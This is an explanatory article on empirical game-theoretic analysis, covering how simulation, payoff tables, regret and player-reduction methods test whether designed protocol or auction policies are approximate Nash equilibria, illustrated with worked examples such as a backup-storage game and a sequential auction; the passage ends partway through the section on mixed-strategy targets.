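# Testing whether designed policies are approximate equilibria by simulation: empirical game-theoretic analysis

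## The question the test answers and the terms it needs

In empirical game-theoretic analysis, an analyst simulates a strategic situation on a computer many times, records what each participant earns, and applies game theory to the results. One use is to test rules of behaviour designed for the participants in a system, such as the nodes of a network or the bidders in an auction. The analyst wants to know whether participants who care only about their own earnings would stick to those rules.

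Designers of network protocols, the rules by which computers on a network interact, face this question once other people start running their software. Wellman, Kim and Duong (2013), in *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains*, write that designers usually first establish what the system does when everyone complies, then ask whether independent participants would choose to comply.

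The answer can be no even for a protocol built around incentives. BitTorrent is a file-sharing system whose users download pieces of a file from one another. To discourage freeloading, its designers chose a tit-for-tat rule under which each user's program mostly sends data to the users who have recently sent it data fastest. In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues left the protocol unchanged but wrote a rival program, BitTyrant, that chooses its partners and sending rates to get the most download for each unit of upload. On live networks, a user with an upload capacity of one megabit per second gained a median 70% in performance. The gain did not depend on whether other users had also switched, but when everyone switched, average performance could fall below that of the ordinary programs.

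Newer systems have the same gap. Crystal, Goren and Kominers (2025), in *Rationally Analyzing Shelby*, found that most protocols for decentralised storage networks, in which independent operators earn money by storing other people's files, came with informal arguments about incentives but no proof. They gave a proof for one protocol, Shelby, which Goren helps to develop.

### A game small enough to write down

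Suppose a designer has written backup software for two operators, A and B, each of whom stores the other's files. Having a backup is worth 12 a month to an operator, and storing the other's files costs 2. An operator could secretly alter the software to throw the files away. An auditor checks in one month out of ten and fines a cheater 15, so a cheater pays an average of 1.5 a month in fines. The table gives each operator's average monthly earnings, with A's first.

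| | B follows | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows** | 10, 10 | −2, 10.5 |
| **A cheats** | 10.5, −2 | −1.5, −1.5 |

A and B are the *players*. "Follow" and "cheat" are *policies*. A policy, which game theorists usually call a *strategy*, is a complete rule for how one player acts in every situation it can meet. A single policy can prescribe different actions in different situations, such as "Store the files until disk prices double, then throw them away." A *strategy profile* assigns a strategy to every player, so this table covers four profiles. A player's *payoff* is what that player earns under a profile. The *target profile* is the one under test, in which every player follows the designed policy.

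Players can also randomise by using a *mixed strategy*, which is a probability distribution over policies. A single policy is called a *pure strategy*. The payoff of a mixed strategy is the average of its policies' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an operator who cheats with probability 0.25 against a partner who follows expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 10.5 = 10.125.

A *deviation* is one player's switch to another policy while all the others keep to the profile, and it is profitable if that player's expected payoff rises. A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile with no profitable deviation. The target profile is not one, because if A starts cheating while B still follows, A's payoff rises from 10 to 10.5. The profile in which both cheat is a Nash equilibrium, because an operator who alone went back to storing would pay 2 instead of 1.5 and get nothing for it. Both operators would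 be far better off if both followed, but a Nash equilibrium only has to be stable. Crystal and colleagues found a similar equilibrium in their model of a storage network whose operators audit one another with nobody checking the auditors. In its only pure-strategy equilibrium, nobody stores anything, nobody audits, and everybody reports that all the audits passed.

Equilibrium alone gives a yes or a no, and a designer will usually want to know how far off the target is. The measure for this is *regret*, the largest expected gain any single player can get by deviating. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2025), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of the field, define it in two steps. Write $\sigma$ for the profile, $\sigma_{-i}$ for the strategies in it of everyone except player $i$, $S_i$ for the policies open to player $i$, $p$ for any one of those policies, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s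 expected payoff. The player's own regret is

$$\epsilon_i(\sigma) = \max_{p \in S_i} \left[\, u_i(p, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \,\right],$$

and the regret of the profile is the largest of these, $\epsilon(\sigma) = \max_i \epsilon_i(\sigma)$. The maximum need only run over pure strategies, because a mixture earns an average of what its component policies earn and so cannot beat the best of them.

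In the backup game, each operator's regret at the target profile is 10.5 − 10 = 0.5, so the profile's regret is also 0.5. If the auditor checked two months in ten, the average fine would be 3, an operator who cheated alone would earn only 9, and the regret would drop to zero.

An *ε-Nash equilibrium* is a profile whose regret is at most ε. An exact Nash equilibrium is the case ε = 0, and with the weaker audits the target profile is a 0.5-Nash equilibrium. Regret is in the same units as the payoffs, so 0.5 has to be judged against the 10 that an honest operator earns. A tester cannot tell from the table whether an operator would tamper with working software for an extra 5%, and so has to choose a *regret threshold*, τ, the largest regret at which the target still counts as stable. Even if regret is low, people may not behave as designed. Wellman, Kim and Duong treat equilibrium as a starting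 point for prediction and would add behavioural theories where they help.

### What a simulator supplies

The backup game has two players and two policies, and its payoffs take a minute to work out. Real systems are seldom this simple. Even a yes-or-no choice in each of 30 distinguishable situations allows more than a billion policies. In a series of auctions, a bidder's policy must specify a bid for every possible valuation of the goods and every possible history of earlier results. Wellman, Kim and Duong list the other usual obstacles in network security: too many players, and dynamics and information too complex to write down.

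Game theorists normally stylise the system, reducing it to a few features so that they can solve it. This has taught them a great deal about markets and conflicts. But Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald point out that the conclusions depend on the simplifications, and that the features that are hard to model may be left out every time.

Programmers can often simulate a system that nobody can solve. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) describes empirical game-theoretic analysis as a toolkit for scenarios that are too complicated to represent analytically but can be queried through a simulator. The analyst picks a profile and runs the simulator, which returns one payoff for each player. The payoffs vary between runs because the environment, and sometimes the policies, involve chance, so the analyst averages them over many runs to estimate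 each player's expected payoff. The *payoff table* holds these averages for the profiles that the analyst has run.

The noise can easily hide the gain that the tester is looking for. In the backup game, a lone cheat is audited on average once in ten months, and gets 12 in a month without an audit and −3 in a month with one. If the tester simulates only ten months, there is about a 35% chance that no audit occurs, and cheating then appears to gain 2 a month, four times the true figure. There is about a 26% chance that two or more audits occur, and cheating then looks worse than following.

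The practice dates from around 2000. In their 2025 survey of this work, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald trace the earliest published game model estimated by simulation to William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation, on agents that bid for places in a supply chain. Walsh then joined researchers at IBM, and in 2002 they published a study of pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three ready-made policies. They called their table of estimated payoffs a heuristic payoff table because the policies in it were rules of thumb. Wellman (2006) gave the approach its present name in *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, and his group at the University of Michigan developed it further, partly by analysing an annual contest between trading programs. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind combined it with deep reinforcement learning, so that a learning algorithm supplies new policies for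 the table, and interest grew quickly.

### From the real system to the payoff table

Four terms distinguish the real system from the successive approximations that lead to a payoff table. The *underlying game* is the real situation, with actual operators and actual costs. The *base game* is the one the simulator defines, with every policy the simulator allows. The *restricted game* allows only the policies on the analyst's list, with exact payoffs. The *empirical game* replaces those exact payoffs with the estimates in the payoff table.

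The base game omits whatever the simulator leaves out of the underlying game. For example, the simulator might schedule audits at random when real operators can guess the date of the next one. More runs would make the payoff estimates more precise but would not correct this error. Only comparison with the real system can expose it.

The restricted game leaves out some of the base game's policies. In the backup game with the stricter audits, following has zero regret against the one alternative in the table. But an operator might keep nothing and, whenever an audit comes, copy the files back from their owner just in time to pass. If each copy costs 5 and audits come two months in ten, this policy costs 1 a month on average and earns 11, so the regret of the target profile is 1. The two-policy table misses this regret because it doesn't include the policy. Crystal and colleagues considered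 a similar trick in Shelby, where an operator who had discarded a piece of data could rebuild it from pieces that others hold. They estimated that each rebuild would take at least ten reads from other operators and that audits would hit each piece more than three times a month. Rebuilding would therefore take over thirty reads a month, while storing the piece costs about as much as two and a half reads, so the trick should not pay in Shelby.

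Omitting policies can make regret in the restricted game lower than in the base game, but never higher, because the maximum over a short list cannot exceed the maximum over a longer list that contains it. A profitable deviation in the restricted game is also profitable in the base game. Finding no profitable deviation in the restricted game is much weaker evidence, because an omitted policy may be one.

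The empirical game differs from the restricted game by sampling error, which can make the estimated regret too high or too low. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald give an example with three bidders and three goods sold one after another. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next good would add to the value of its winnings, and the payoffs are averages over 10,000 simulations of each profile. When all three bid 0.3, each earns an estimated 51.5, and a bidder who switches to 0.5 gets 44.2, so switching almost certainly lowers its payoff. When all three bid 0.5, each earns 36.8, and a bidder who switches to 0.3 gets 36.9, for an estimated regret of 0.1. That could be a small real gain or an accident of sampling, and running more simulations would reduce the error in the averages and help tell which. More runs of these three policies would not show how a bidder would do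 by offering 0.2 or by planning ahead for the later auctions.

### Checking a profile and finding one

The designer has already chosen a profile to test, which greatly reduces the work. To compute the regret of a pure profile, the analyst needs payoffs only for that profile and for each profile that one player can reach by switching policies. With twenty players and five policies each, there are 80 such deviations, while the full table has 5²⁰ profiles, about 95 trillion. If the players are interchangeable and all use the same policy, four deviations are enough, because it makes no difference which player switches. A mixed profile requires more computation, since the players' random draws can produce many different pure profiles.

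Finding an equilibrium from scratch is harder than checking a given profile against a complete table, which takes only subtraction and comparison, because each player's best policy depends on what the others do. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, review how hard this is in the worst case. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the best guarantee they report for a fast algorithm in two-player games is an ε of about 0.31, so a player might still gain almost a third of the payoff range by deviating. Known guarantees get weaker as players are added. Deng and colleagues also prove, assuming a conjecture about the hardness of such problems, that for any ε below 1 there is some fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time deterministic algorithm can always find an ε-Nash equilibrium. These limits are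 for the worst games, and analysts routinely find equilibria in the small empirical games they build.

The test checks whether any one participant would gain by abandoning the design while everyone else follows it. This is a narrower question than what the participants will do, which is closer to what Wellman, Kim and Duong asked when they searched for equilibria and then measured how compliant those were. The test does not show whether the participants would ever come to follow the design, since the same game may have other equilibria, and it does not cover groups that abandon the design together.

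The hard part of checking is finding the player's best policy. The maximum in the regret formula runs over every policy the player could adopt, and nobody can list them all in the base game, so the analyst has to search. This search is still easier than searching for an equilibrium because the other players' policies stay fixed, which leaves an ordinary optimisation problem with a single decision-maker.

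## Setting up the game to be tested

Before searching for a better policy, the analyst has to decide who the players are, what each of them earns and which policies to try first.

### Players and roles

A player is whoever chooses a policy and collects the payoff. A company that runs fifty storage nodes and picks the software for all of them is one player. Participants whose behaviour the analyst holds fixed are not players. For example, Wellman and colleagues studied introduction-based routing, a protocol under which a computer can contact an unfamiliar computer only through introductions. They included attackers in the simulated network but gave them a fixed script, so the results hold for that script and might change if attackers adapted to the defence.

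The remaining nodes had four *roles*: clients, servers, the internet service providers that connect them, and the root nodes that link the providers. Players in the same role are interchangeable. According to *Understanding Financial Market Behavior through Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Brinkman, 2018), two players in the same role must have the same available policies, be identical before any chance events, and not coordinate, and swapping them must not affect any other player. A game with one role is *symmetric*, and a game with several is *role-symmetric*.

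Putting different kinds of players in one role can hide a profitable deviation. Under the stricter audits in the previous section, a backup operator who cheats pays an average of 3 a month in fines. Suppose storage costs 1 a month for half the operators and 3.5 for the other half. On average, an operator earns 9.75 by following and 9 by cheating alone, so the target looks stable. But an operator with expensive disks earns 8.5 by following and 9 by cheating alone.

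If the analyst gives the two kinds of operator separate roles, the regret is 0.5. The analyst can instead keep one role, let chance assign the costs at the start of each run, and add a policy that cheats only when disks are expensive. That policy earns 10 on average, so the regret is 0.25. Both figures are correct. The first is the gain to an operator who already knows its disks are expensive, and the second is the expected gain to one who doesn't know yet.

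### What the payoff measures

The payoff has to include everything that would lead a participant to prefer one policy to another. Cassell (2014), in *Scaling Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, models people choosing among public Wi-Fi access points. In each period, a client has jobs to send and can spread them over several access points. The delay at an access point grows with the work queued there and with *probes*, test messages clients send to find out how busy it is. A client's cost is the longest delay among the access points it used, plus a fixed penalty for each access point beyond the first.

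Small changes to this formula can reverse a comparison. Suppose a client can send all its work to one access point with a delay of 5, or split it between two with delays of 2 and 6. If the formula used the average delay, splitting would come to 4 and look better. Under Cassell's rule, it comes to 6 plus the extra charge and looks worse.

It also matters when the analyst values the traders' holdings. In one of Brinkman's examples, a buyer values a share at 10 more than its market value. The buyer sees a market value of 100 and leaves an open order to buy at that price. The market value then drops to 50, and a seller who knows this takes the order. The buyer has paid 100 for a share now worth 60 to it, a loss of 40. If the analyst valued the share when the buyer placed the order, the same trade would count as a gain of 10, and leaving orders open would look much safer than it is. Brinkman values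 holdings at the end of the trading period.

Leaving something out of the simulator can make the analyst wrongly pass or wrongly fail a design. Under the stricter audits, a lone cheat in the backup game earns 9, while following the policy earns 10. But if the cheat can rent out its empty disks for 1.5 a month, it earns 10.5, and a simulator without a rental market would wrongly pass the design. Leaving out a cost that only deviators bear, such as the cost of writing modified software, can make the analyst fail a design that people would have followed.

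### The starting list of policies

The list should contain at least the designed policy and one that ignores the design. For every role in the routing study, Wellman and colleagues included the settings that the protocol's designers recommended and a policy that makes introductions and accepts connections regardless of the other node's reputation. The next policies to add are known cheats, such as a storage provider deleting the files and fetching them back only when an audit comes.

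Most policies also have numbers that a participant could change. Brinkman's traders demand a profit on each trade, which they draw at random up to some maximum. The first list had seven maximums, from 0 to 2,000, with gaps that widened roughly exponentially so that a few policies covered a wide range. Brinkman then added six policies that had been best responses to earlier equilibria, and a later section describes how to automate this. Where a policy has separable parts, the analyst can combine them, as Cassell did by pairing every rule for choosing access points with every rule for probing.

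Shortening the list by dropping policies that do badly against copies of themselves can remove policies that are played in equilibrium. For example, one of Brinkman's thirteen policies takes an existing offer that yields a modest profit, and otherwise posts a price so poor that nobody will accept it. If every trader used this policy, no trade would ever happen. But it can be profitable alongside other policies, and it appeared in several of the equilibria that Brinkman found.

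### Which policies count as compliant

Some designs leave settings for participants to adjust, so more than one policy can comply. In introduction-based routing, for example, each node keeps reputation scores for the nodes it deals with. It can adjust how good a reputation must be before it makes or accepts an introduction, when to end a connection, and how much to change a score after feedback. Wellman and colleagues defined a region of these settings and counted a policy as compliant only if its settings fell inside it. Their method also allows a graded score, which is positive for compliant policies and higher for more compliant ones. To score a whole profile, they weighted each role by its number of players.

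A policy can have positive regret even if no operator gains by violating the design. Suppose the backup software lets operators check their partner's copies either weekly, which is the default, or monthly, which saves 0.2 a month. The default then has a regret of at least 0.2, but an operator who switches to monthly checks is still using the design as intended. The tester should therefore report the largest gain from a compliant alternative separately from the largest gain from a non-compliant one.

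A gain from switching to a compliant alternative still matters. If every operator moved to monthly checks, cheating might go unnoticed for longer and become worthwhile, so the tester should rerun the test with monthly checks as the target. The tester should also fix the boundary of the region before seeing any results, since a large enough region would let almost any design pass.

### What symmetry saves

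With *n* players and *k* policies there are *k*ⁿ profiles if it matters who uses which policy. In a symmetric game it only matters how many players use each one. To count these profiles, write the players as *n* dots in a row and use *k* − 1 bars to separate those using the first policy from those using the second, and so on. Every arrangement of the *n* + *k* − 1 symbols is one profile, so the number of profiles is the number of ways to choose which symbols are dots:

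$$\binom{n+k-1}{n}.$$

In the previous section's example of three bidders with three policies each, symmetry reduces the number of profiles from 27 to 10. In Cassell's example of a market with 100 participants and three policies each, it reduces the number from about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 5,151.

The number of profiles still grows quickly. Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, point out that a game with 15 players and 15 policies has over 77 million profiles, which would take more than two years to simulate at one second each.

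In a role-symmetric game, the total number of profiles is the product of the number of profiles within each role. Ten buyers and ten sellers with two policies each have 11 × 11 = 121 profiles, against about a million without symmetry. The largest network in the routing study had 4,851 clients, 49 servers, 49 providers and 7 roots. With two policies per role, it has 4,852 × 50 × 50 × 8, or about 97 million, profiles. At ten minutes a run, simulating each profile once would take a single processor more than 1,800 years.

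Testing a pure target still requires simulating few profiles, for the reason given in the previous section. This network would need five: the target and one deviation for each role. The large profile counts matter when the target is mixed, or when it fails the test and the analyst wants to know what the participants would do instead.

### Replacing many players with a few

*Player reduction* approximates a game with many players by a game with a few players, each representing a group. Every simulation still includes the full population, but the analyst has fewer profiles to simulate.

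Suppose 25 operators form a pool that spreads each operator's files over all the others. The files survive if at most four operators cheat, and while they survive, the backup is worth 12 a month to each operator. Following the design costs 2, cheating costs an average of 1.5 in fines, and a third policy, storing everything twice, costs 4. When everyone follows the design, each operator earns 10. A lone cheat earns 10.5, so the regret of the target is 0.5. The full game has 351 profiles.

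Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2005) proposed *hierarchical reduction* in *Approximate strategic reasoning through hierarchical reduction of large symmetric games*. With five reduced players, each picks the policy for a block of five operators. If two reduced players follow, one cheats and two store twice, the analyst simulates 10 operators following, 5 cheating and 10 storing twice, and reads all the payoffs from that run. The reduced game has 21 profiles.

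When a reduced player switches from following to cheating, five operators switch at once, the files are lost, and each cheating operator earns −1.5 instead of 10. The target's regret in the reduced game is therefore zero, but a stability test measures what one operator could gain by deviating alone, which is 0.5.

The reduced game can also lead an analyst to reject a true equilibrium. If the pool's files instead survive whenever at least five operators store them, everyone cheating is an equilibrium, as it was with two operators, because one operator storing alone cannot save the files. But in the reduced game a single switch produces five storers, each earning 10, so switching looks profitable. Wiedenbeck and Wellman describe the same pair of errors in a game where agents pay to create links in a shared network.

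Ficici, Parkes and Pfeffer (2012), in *Learning and Solving Many-Player Games through a Cluster-Based Representation*, point out that a group of independent agents is not a single decision-maker. Their remedy, *twins reduction*, has two players for each role. In the pool, each twin stands for one operator when the analyst calculates its own payoff, and for the other 24 operators when the analyst calculates the other twin's payoff. Suppose one twin cheats and the other follows. The cheat's payoff is 10.5, taken from a simulation with one cheat and 24 followers. The follower's payoff is −2, taken from a different simulation with one follower and 24 cheats. This gives the correct regret of 0.5 for the target, and the analyst simulates only nine full-size profiles. The reduction is very coarse, however, because no profile of the pool has more than two policies in use.

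Wiedenbeck and Wellman's *deviation-preserving reduction* keeps the single-operator view but allows more players. With five reduced players, each counts as one operator in its own payoff and treats each of the other four as six operators. Take again the reduced profile in which two follow, one cheats and two store twice. The analyst now needs three simulations, one for each payoff:

| Payoff to a player who | Operators following | Operators cheating | Operators storing twice |
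|---|---|---|---|
| follows | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| cheats | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| stores twice | 12 | 6 | 7 |

In the first row, the player is one follower, and its four opponents (one following, one cheating, two storing twice) count for six operators each. The four opponents can be split among the three policies in 15 ways, and the player can use any of the three against each split, which makes 45 profiles. In general, a reduction to *n* players with *k* policies has *k* × C(*n* + *k* − 2, *n* − 1) profiles.

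Wiedenbeck and Wellman prove that a profile in which everyone uses the same pure policy is an equilibrium of the reduced game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the full game. Checking for equilibrium means comparing the payoff when everyone uses the policy with the payoff to one player who switches while the rest keep to it. The reduced game takes both payoffs directly from the corresponding full-game profiles, so the regret is also the same. The proof also covers twins reduction, which is the two-player case.

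| | Profiles to simulate | Gain from cheating when all others follow |
|---|---|---|
| Full game | 351 | 0.5 |
| Hierarchical, 5 players | 21 | −11.5 |
| Twins | 9 | 0.5 |
| Deviation-preserving, 5 players | 45 | 0.5 |

The same methods work with several roles. If ten buyers and ten sellers are reduced to two players per role, then to calculate one reduced buyer's payoff, we let that player represent one buyer, the other reduced buyer represent nine, and each reduced seller represent five sellers.

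All three reductions rely on payoffs changing smoothly as players move from one policy to another. In the pool they jump, because the fifth cheat destroys everybody's files. The full game has an equilibrium in which each operator cheats about 6% of the time. Cheating saves 0.5, but this is offset by about one chance in 24 of being the fifth cheat and losing 12. Neither twins reduction nor the five-player deviation-preserving reduction can find this equilibrium. The opponents in those games switch in blocks of 24 or 6, so no single operator is ever the fifth cheat, and cheating always has a payoff 0.5 higher than following. The only equilibrium left is the one where everyone cheats, which is also an equilibrium of the full game but much worse for the operators. An analyst using these reductions would correctly conclude that the target fails, but could be badly wrong about what would replace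 it.

### How accurate the reductions are

Wellman, Reeves and colleagues tested hierarchical reduction on an auction with a known solution. Four bidders each have a private value between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In equilibrium each bids 3/4 of its value. Reducing the auction to two players with two bids each gives 2/3, which is lower because a player with two bids gains nothing by outbidding itself. Analysing a two-bidder auction instead would give 1/2. In the four-bidder auction, bidding 1/2 has nearly ten times the regret of bidding 2/3. However, the researchers warn that in the worst case the reduced game's equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from an equilibrium of the full game.

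In a game where 100 vendors of two types choose between two locations, Ficici and colleagues compared using one player per type with the twins reduction. With one player per type, the resulting policies had an average regret of 17.56, about as large as the vendors' average loss of 17.69. With twins, the average regret was 3.06. They estimated the payoffs by fitting linear equations to 15 observed rounds, which suits this game because a vendor's payoff is the sum of its neighbours' separate effects. Wiedenbeck and Wellman found that in games with nonlinear payoffs, estimating payoffs this way made the regret an order of magnitude worse, so twins reduction needs direct simulation in those games.

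Twins reduction can also be too coarse. Ficici and colleagues tested a game in which ten people each decide whether to visit a bar with limited room. When the bar held six, the twins solution had a regret of 0.84, which was lower than the 1.81 for a two-player hierarchical reduction but higher than the 0.21 for a five-player one.

Wiedenbeck and Wellman ran the broadest comparison. To measure errors, they needed full games small enough to analyse, so most had 12 players and six policies, with 250 random games in each test. They solved each reduced game and calculated the regret of its solution in the full game. In every type of game they tried, deviation-preserving reduction gave lower regret than the smallest hierarchical reduction with at least as many profiles, and almost every difference was statistically significant.

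They also measured how far each solution was from the full game's equilibrium, on a scale from 0 for identical mixtures to about 1.4 for two different pure policies. In congestion games, where a facility gets worse as more players use it, four-player reductions were off by 0.022 for the deviation-preserving method and 0.117 for the hierarchical one. In a simulated credit network with defaults, the errors were much larger, at 0.640 and 0.860 respectively. With six players, the hierarchical method did better there, with an error of 0.467 against 0.564. So the deviation-preserving method is the better default, but its solution may still be far from the true equilibrium.

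Brinkman used this reduction to shrink markets of up to 216 traders, too large for anyone to solve in full, to six players. Brinkman then returned to the full-size markets, simulated more deviations from each equilibrium, and calculated a 95% confidence upper bound on its regret. For the 216-trader markets, the bounds ran from 7 to 44, while the private value traders placed on buying or selling a share had a standard deviation of about 2,200 in the same units. The reduction can introduce errors only for mixed equilibria, and their bounds were close to those for pure equilibria. Brinkman concludes that the regret due to the reduction may be small compared with the variability of the models.

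This is good evidence that the equilibria Brinkman reported are nearly stable against the thirteen policies on the list, but it doesn't show whether the reduction hid other equilibria. Other analysts should still follow Brinkman's procedure of using the reduced game to find candidate equilibria, then measuring each candidate's regret with the full population.

Large games can also be analyzed without player reduction. In *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019) train neural networks on a tiny fraction of a game's outcomes to predict what a player would earn by deviating from any mixed-strategy profile.

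### When groups can deviate together

A design with zero regret may still fail if participants can coordinate. Suppose that operators in the pool audit one another in fixed pairs. If only one partner cheats, the other reports it, and the cheater earns 9 a month after fines averaging 3, compared with 10 for following the policy. But if both partners cheat and vouch for each other, they pay no fines and earn 12 each.

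To test for group deviations, an analyst has to change the policy list as well as the profiles. "Cheat and vouch for your partner" is useless to an operator acting alone, so a search for single-player deviations can leave it out. The analyst also has to decide what counts as a successful group deviation. Usually every member must gain, but if members can pay one another, it is enough for the group's total payoff to rise.

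Symmetry greatly reduces the number of extra profiles. In a symmetric game with a pure target, allowing groups of up to *m* players to deviate requires C(*m* + *k* − 1, *m*) − 1 profiles besides the target. With the pool's original three policies (*k* = 3), that means 2 extra profiles if only one operator can deviate, 5 for groups of up to two, 20 for groups of up to five, and 350 if all 25 can deviate together. Without symmetry, single deviations require 50 profiles and groups of up to five require about 1.9 million.

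Coordination also tends to break the symmetry. Two cheats who audit each other earn more than two who don't, so the analyst has to simulate both cases for each pair of deviations.

Hierarchical reduction, which Wellman and colleagues used in the routing study, tests joint moves, but only those in which a whole block switches to the same policy. It can therefore miss a group's best plan even when the group is exactly the size of a block. If one company owned five of the 25 operators in the original pool, it would earn 50 a month if all five followed and lose 7.5 if all five cheated. If four cheated and the fifth followed, the files would stay alive and the company would earn 52.

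## Filling the payoff table and computing regret

To test a pure target profile, the analyst simulates the target and every profile in which exactly one player has switched to another policy. Player $i$ has $|S_i|$ policies and can switch to any except the one it already uses, so *n* players have $\sum_i |S_i| - n$ deviations in total.

Finding an equilibrium usually takes far more profiles than checking a given target. *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games* (Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2008) counts how many profiles a search algorithm examines before it has found a pure equilibrium and checked every deviation from it. In games with five players, five policies each and random payoffs, the algorithm examined 53% of the 3,125 profiles on average, or about 1,670, while checking one given target takes 21. The difference is much smaller in congestion games, where repeatedly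 moving players to better policies soon leads to an equilibrium. In four-player congestion games with 65,536 profiles, the algorithm needed about 100, including the 61 required to check the final answer.

### Reading a heuristic payoff table

When players are interchangeable, the analyst can keep the estimates in a *heuristic payoff table*, which has one row for each profile. Each row lists the number of players using each policy on the left and the average payoff to a player using that policy on the right.

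Wellman and colleagues build such a table for the three-bidder sequential auction described earlier, using 10,000 runs for each row. A bid of 0.3 means the bidder offers 0.3 times what the good would add to the value of its winnings. The highest bidder wins each good and pays its own bid. Each run starts by randomly drawing what the goods are worth to each bidder.

| Row | Bidders at 0.3 | Bidders at 0.5 | Bidders at 0.7 | Payoff at 0.3 | Payoff at 0.5 | Payoff at 0.7 |
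|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | 0 | 0 | 51.5 | – | – |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 | 0 | 44.7 | 44.2 | – |
| 3rd | 2 | 0 | 1 | 39.8 | – | 28.9 |
| 4th | 1 | 2 | 0 | 36.9 | 40.9 | – |
| 5th | 1 | 1 | 1 | 32.0 | 37.6 | 27.0 |
| 6th | 1 | 0 | 2 | 28.0 | – | 25.6 |
| 7th | 0 | 3 | 0 | – | 36.8 | – |
| 8th | 0 | 2 | 1 | – | 33.3 | 25.6 |
| 9th | 0 | 1 | 2 | – | 29.9 | 23.9 |
| 10th | 0 | 0 | 3 | – | – | 22.0 |

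A deviator's payoff is the new policy's payoff in the row with one fewer player on the old policy and one more on the new policy. If the target is for everyone to bid 0.3, a switch to 0.5 moves the game from the first row to the second, and a switch to 0.7 moves it to the third. The deviator earns less in both rows than the 51.5 it gets by bidding 0.3, so the regret is 0.

If everyone bids 0.5, the deviations are in the fourth and eighth rows, and the regret is the 0.1 mentioned earlier. If everyone bids 0.7, each earns 22.0 and could earn 29.9 by switching to 0.5, so the regret is 7.9.

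Comparing payoffs within a row gives the wrong answer, because a bidder that switches policy moves the game to a different row. In the fourth row, the two bidders at 0.5 earn 40.9 each and the one at 0.3 earns 36.9, so 0.5 looks better by 4. But if the low bidder switched to 0.5, all three would be at 0.5 and it would earn 36.8, 0.1 less than before. If one of the high bidders switched to 0.3 instead, it would earn 44.7, a gain of 3.8.

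The target can also assign different policies to interchangeable players. If it assigns a bid of 0.3 to two bidders and 0.5 to the third, the analyst has to check deviations by both kinds of player, four in total. Neither bidder at 0.3 gains by switching, but the one at 0.5 would gain 7.3 by switching to 0.3, so the regret is 7.3.

The regret of 0 for bidding 0.3 doesn't show by how much the target passed. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games* (Kiekintveld, 2008) leaves the player's current policy out of the maximum when the profile is pure, so regret can be negative. By that definition, the regret here is 44.2 − 51.5 = −7.3, which means even the best deviation lowers the player's payoff by 7.3. Testers can usefully report this margin beside the ordinary regret.

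Wellman and colleagues find that everyone bidding 0.3 is the only pure equilibrium in this table. It is an equilibrium by a margin of 7.3, but its uniqueness depends on a margin of only 0.1, between 36.9 and 36.8, which could easily be sampling error.

The same kind of table works for larger games. *From Competition to Centralization* (2024) studies the auctions in which companies called builders compete to supply the next block of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. With ten builders and three policies there are 59,049 profiles, but a table of counts needs only 66 rows. Each builder in a run has its own chance of access to transactions, drawn from a common distribution, so the study records the average payoff of all the builders using a policy. A gain calculated from these averages is what a builder would expect before learning how good its access is. A builder who already knows may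 have more to gain, as with the cheap and expensive disks in the previous section.

### The same policy with five bidders

Wellman and colleagues also simulated the auction with five bidders. They list eight of its 21 rows:

| Row | Bidders at 0.3 | Bidders at 0.5 | Bidders at 0.7 | Payoff at 0.3 | Payoff at 0.5 | Payoff at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 0 | 0 | 37.6 | – | – |
| 2nd | 4 | 1 | 0 | 32.0 | 39.2 | – |
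| 3rd | 4 | 0 | 1 | 28.5 | – | 26.7 |
| 4th | 3 | 2 | 0 | 26.1 | 36.3 | – |
| 5th | 3 | 1 | 1 | 22.5 | 33.8 | 25.4 |
| 6th | 3 | 0 | 2 | 19.2 | – | 24.0 |
| 7th | 2 | 1 | 2 | 15.2 | 27.5 | 22.4 |
| 8th | 0 | 0 | 5 | – | – | 16.1 |

With five bidders, each earns 37.6 when all bid 0.3, and one who switches to 0.5 earns 39.2. The regret is now 1.6, about 4% of a compliant bidder's earnings, so the policy that passed with three bidders fails unless the tester's threshold allows a gain that large. A low bid saves money on each good won, but it wins less often as the number of rivals grows, and at some point the lost profit exceeds the savings. For the same reason, the equilibrium bid in the previous section's single-item auction rises from 1/2 of a bidder's value with two bidders to 3/4 with four.

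The deviator gains 1.6, while the four bidders who stay at 0.3 each drop from 37.6 to 32.0, a combined loss of 22.4. Regret leaves out this loss because it measures only how much a player can gain by switching. A designer who cares about the loss can calculate it from the same rows without running more simulations.

A verdict therefore applies to a particular number of players. If the designer can't control how many people will take part, the analyst should repeat the check for several player counts. For the auction, each repeat takes only three profiles.

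### When the target is a mixed strategy

Some targets are mixtures, in which players choose among policies at random. The number of opponents using each policy then varies from one play to the next, so the analyst has to average payoffs over the possible counts. The *deviation payoff* of a policy is a player's expected payoff from using it while all the others draw their policies from the target mixture.

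Wiedenbeck and Brinkman (2023), in *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs*, write it as a sum over the ways the opponents can turn out. Let $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ be the numbers of opponents using each of the *k* policies, so that the counts add up to $n-1$. Let $v_p(c)$ be the payoff in the table to a player using policy *p* against those opponents, and let $\sigma_j$ be the probability that the mixture puts on policy *j*. Then

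$$u_p(\sigma) = \sum_{c} v_p(c)\, \frac{(n-1)!}{c_1!\, c_2! \cdots c_k!} \prod_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j^{\,c_j}.$$

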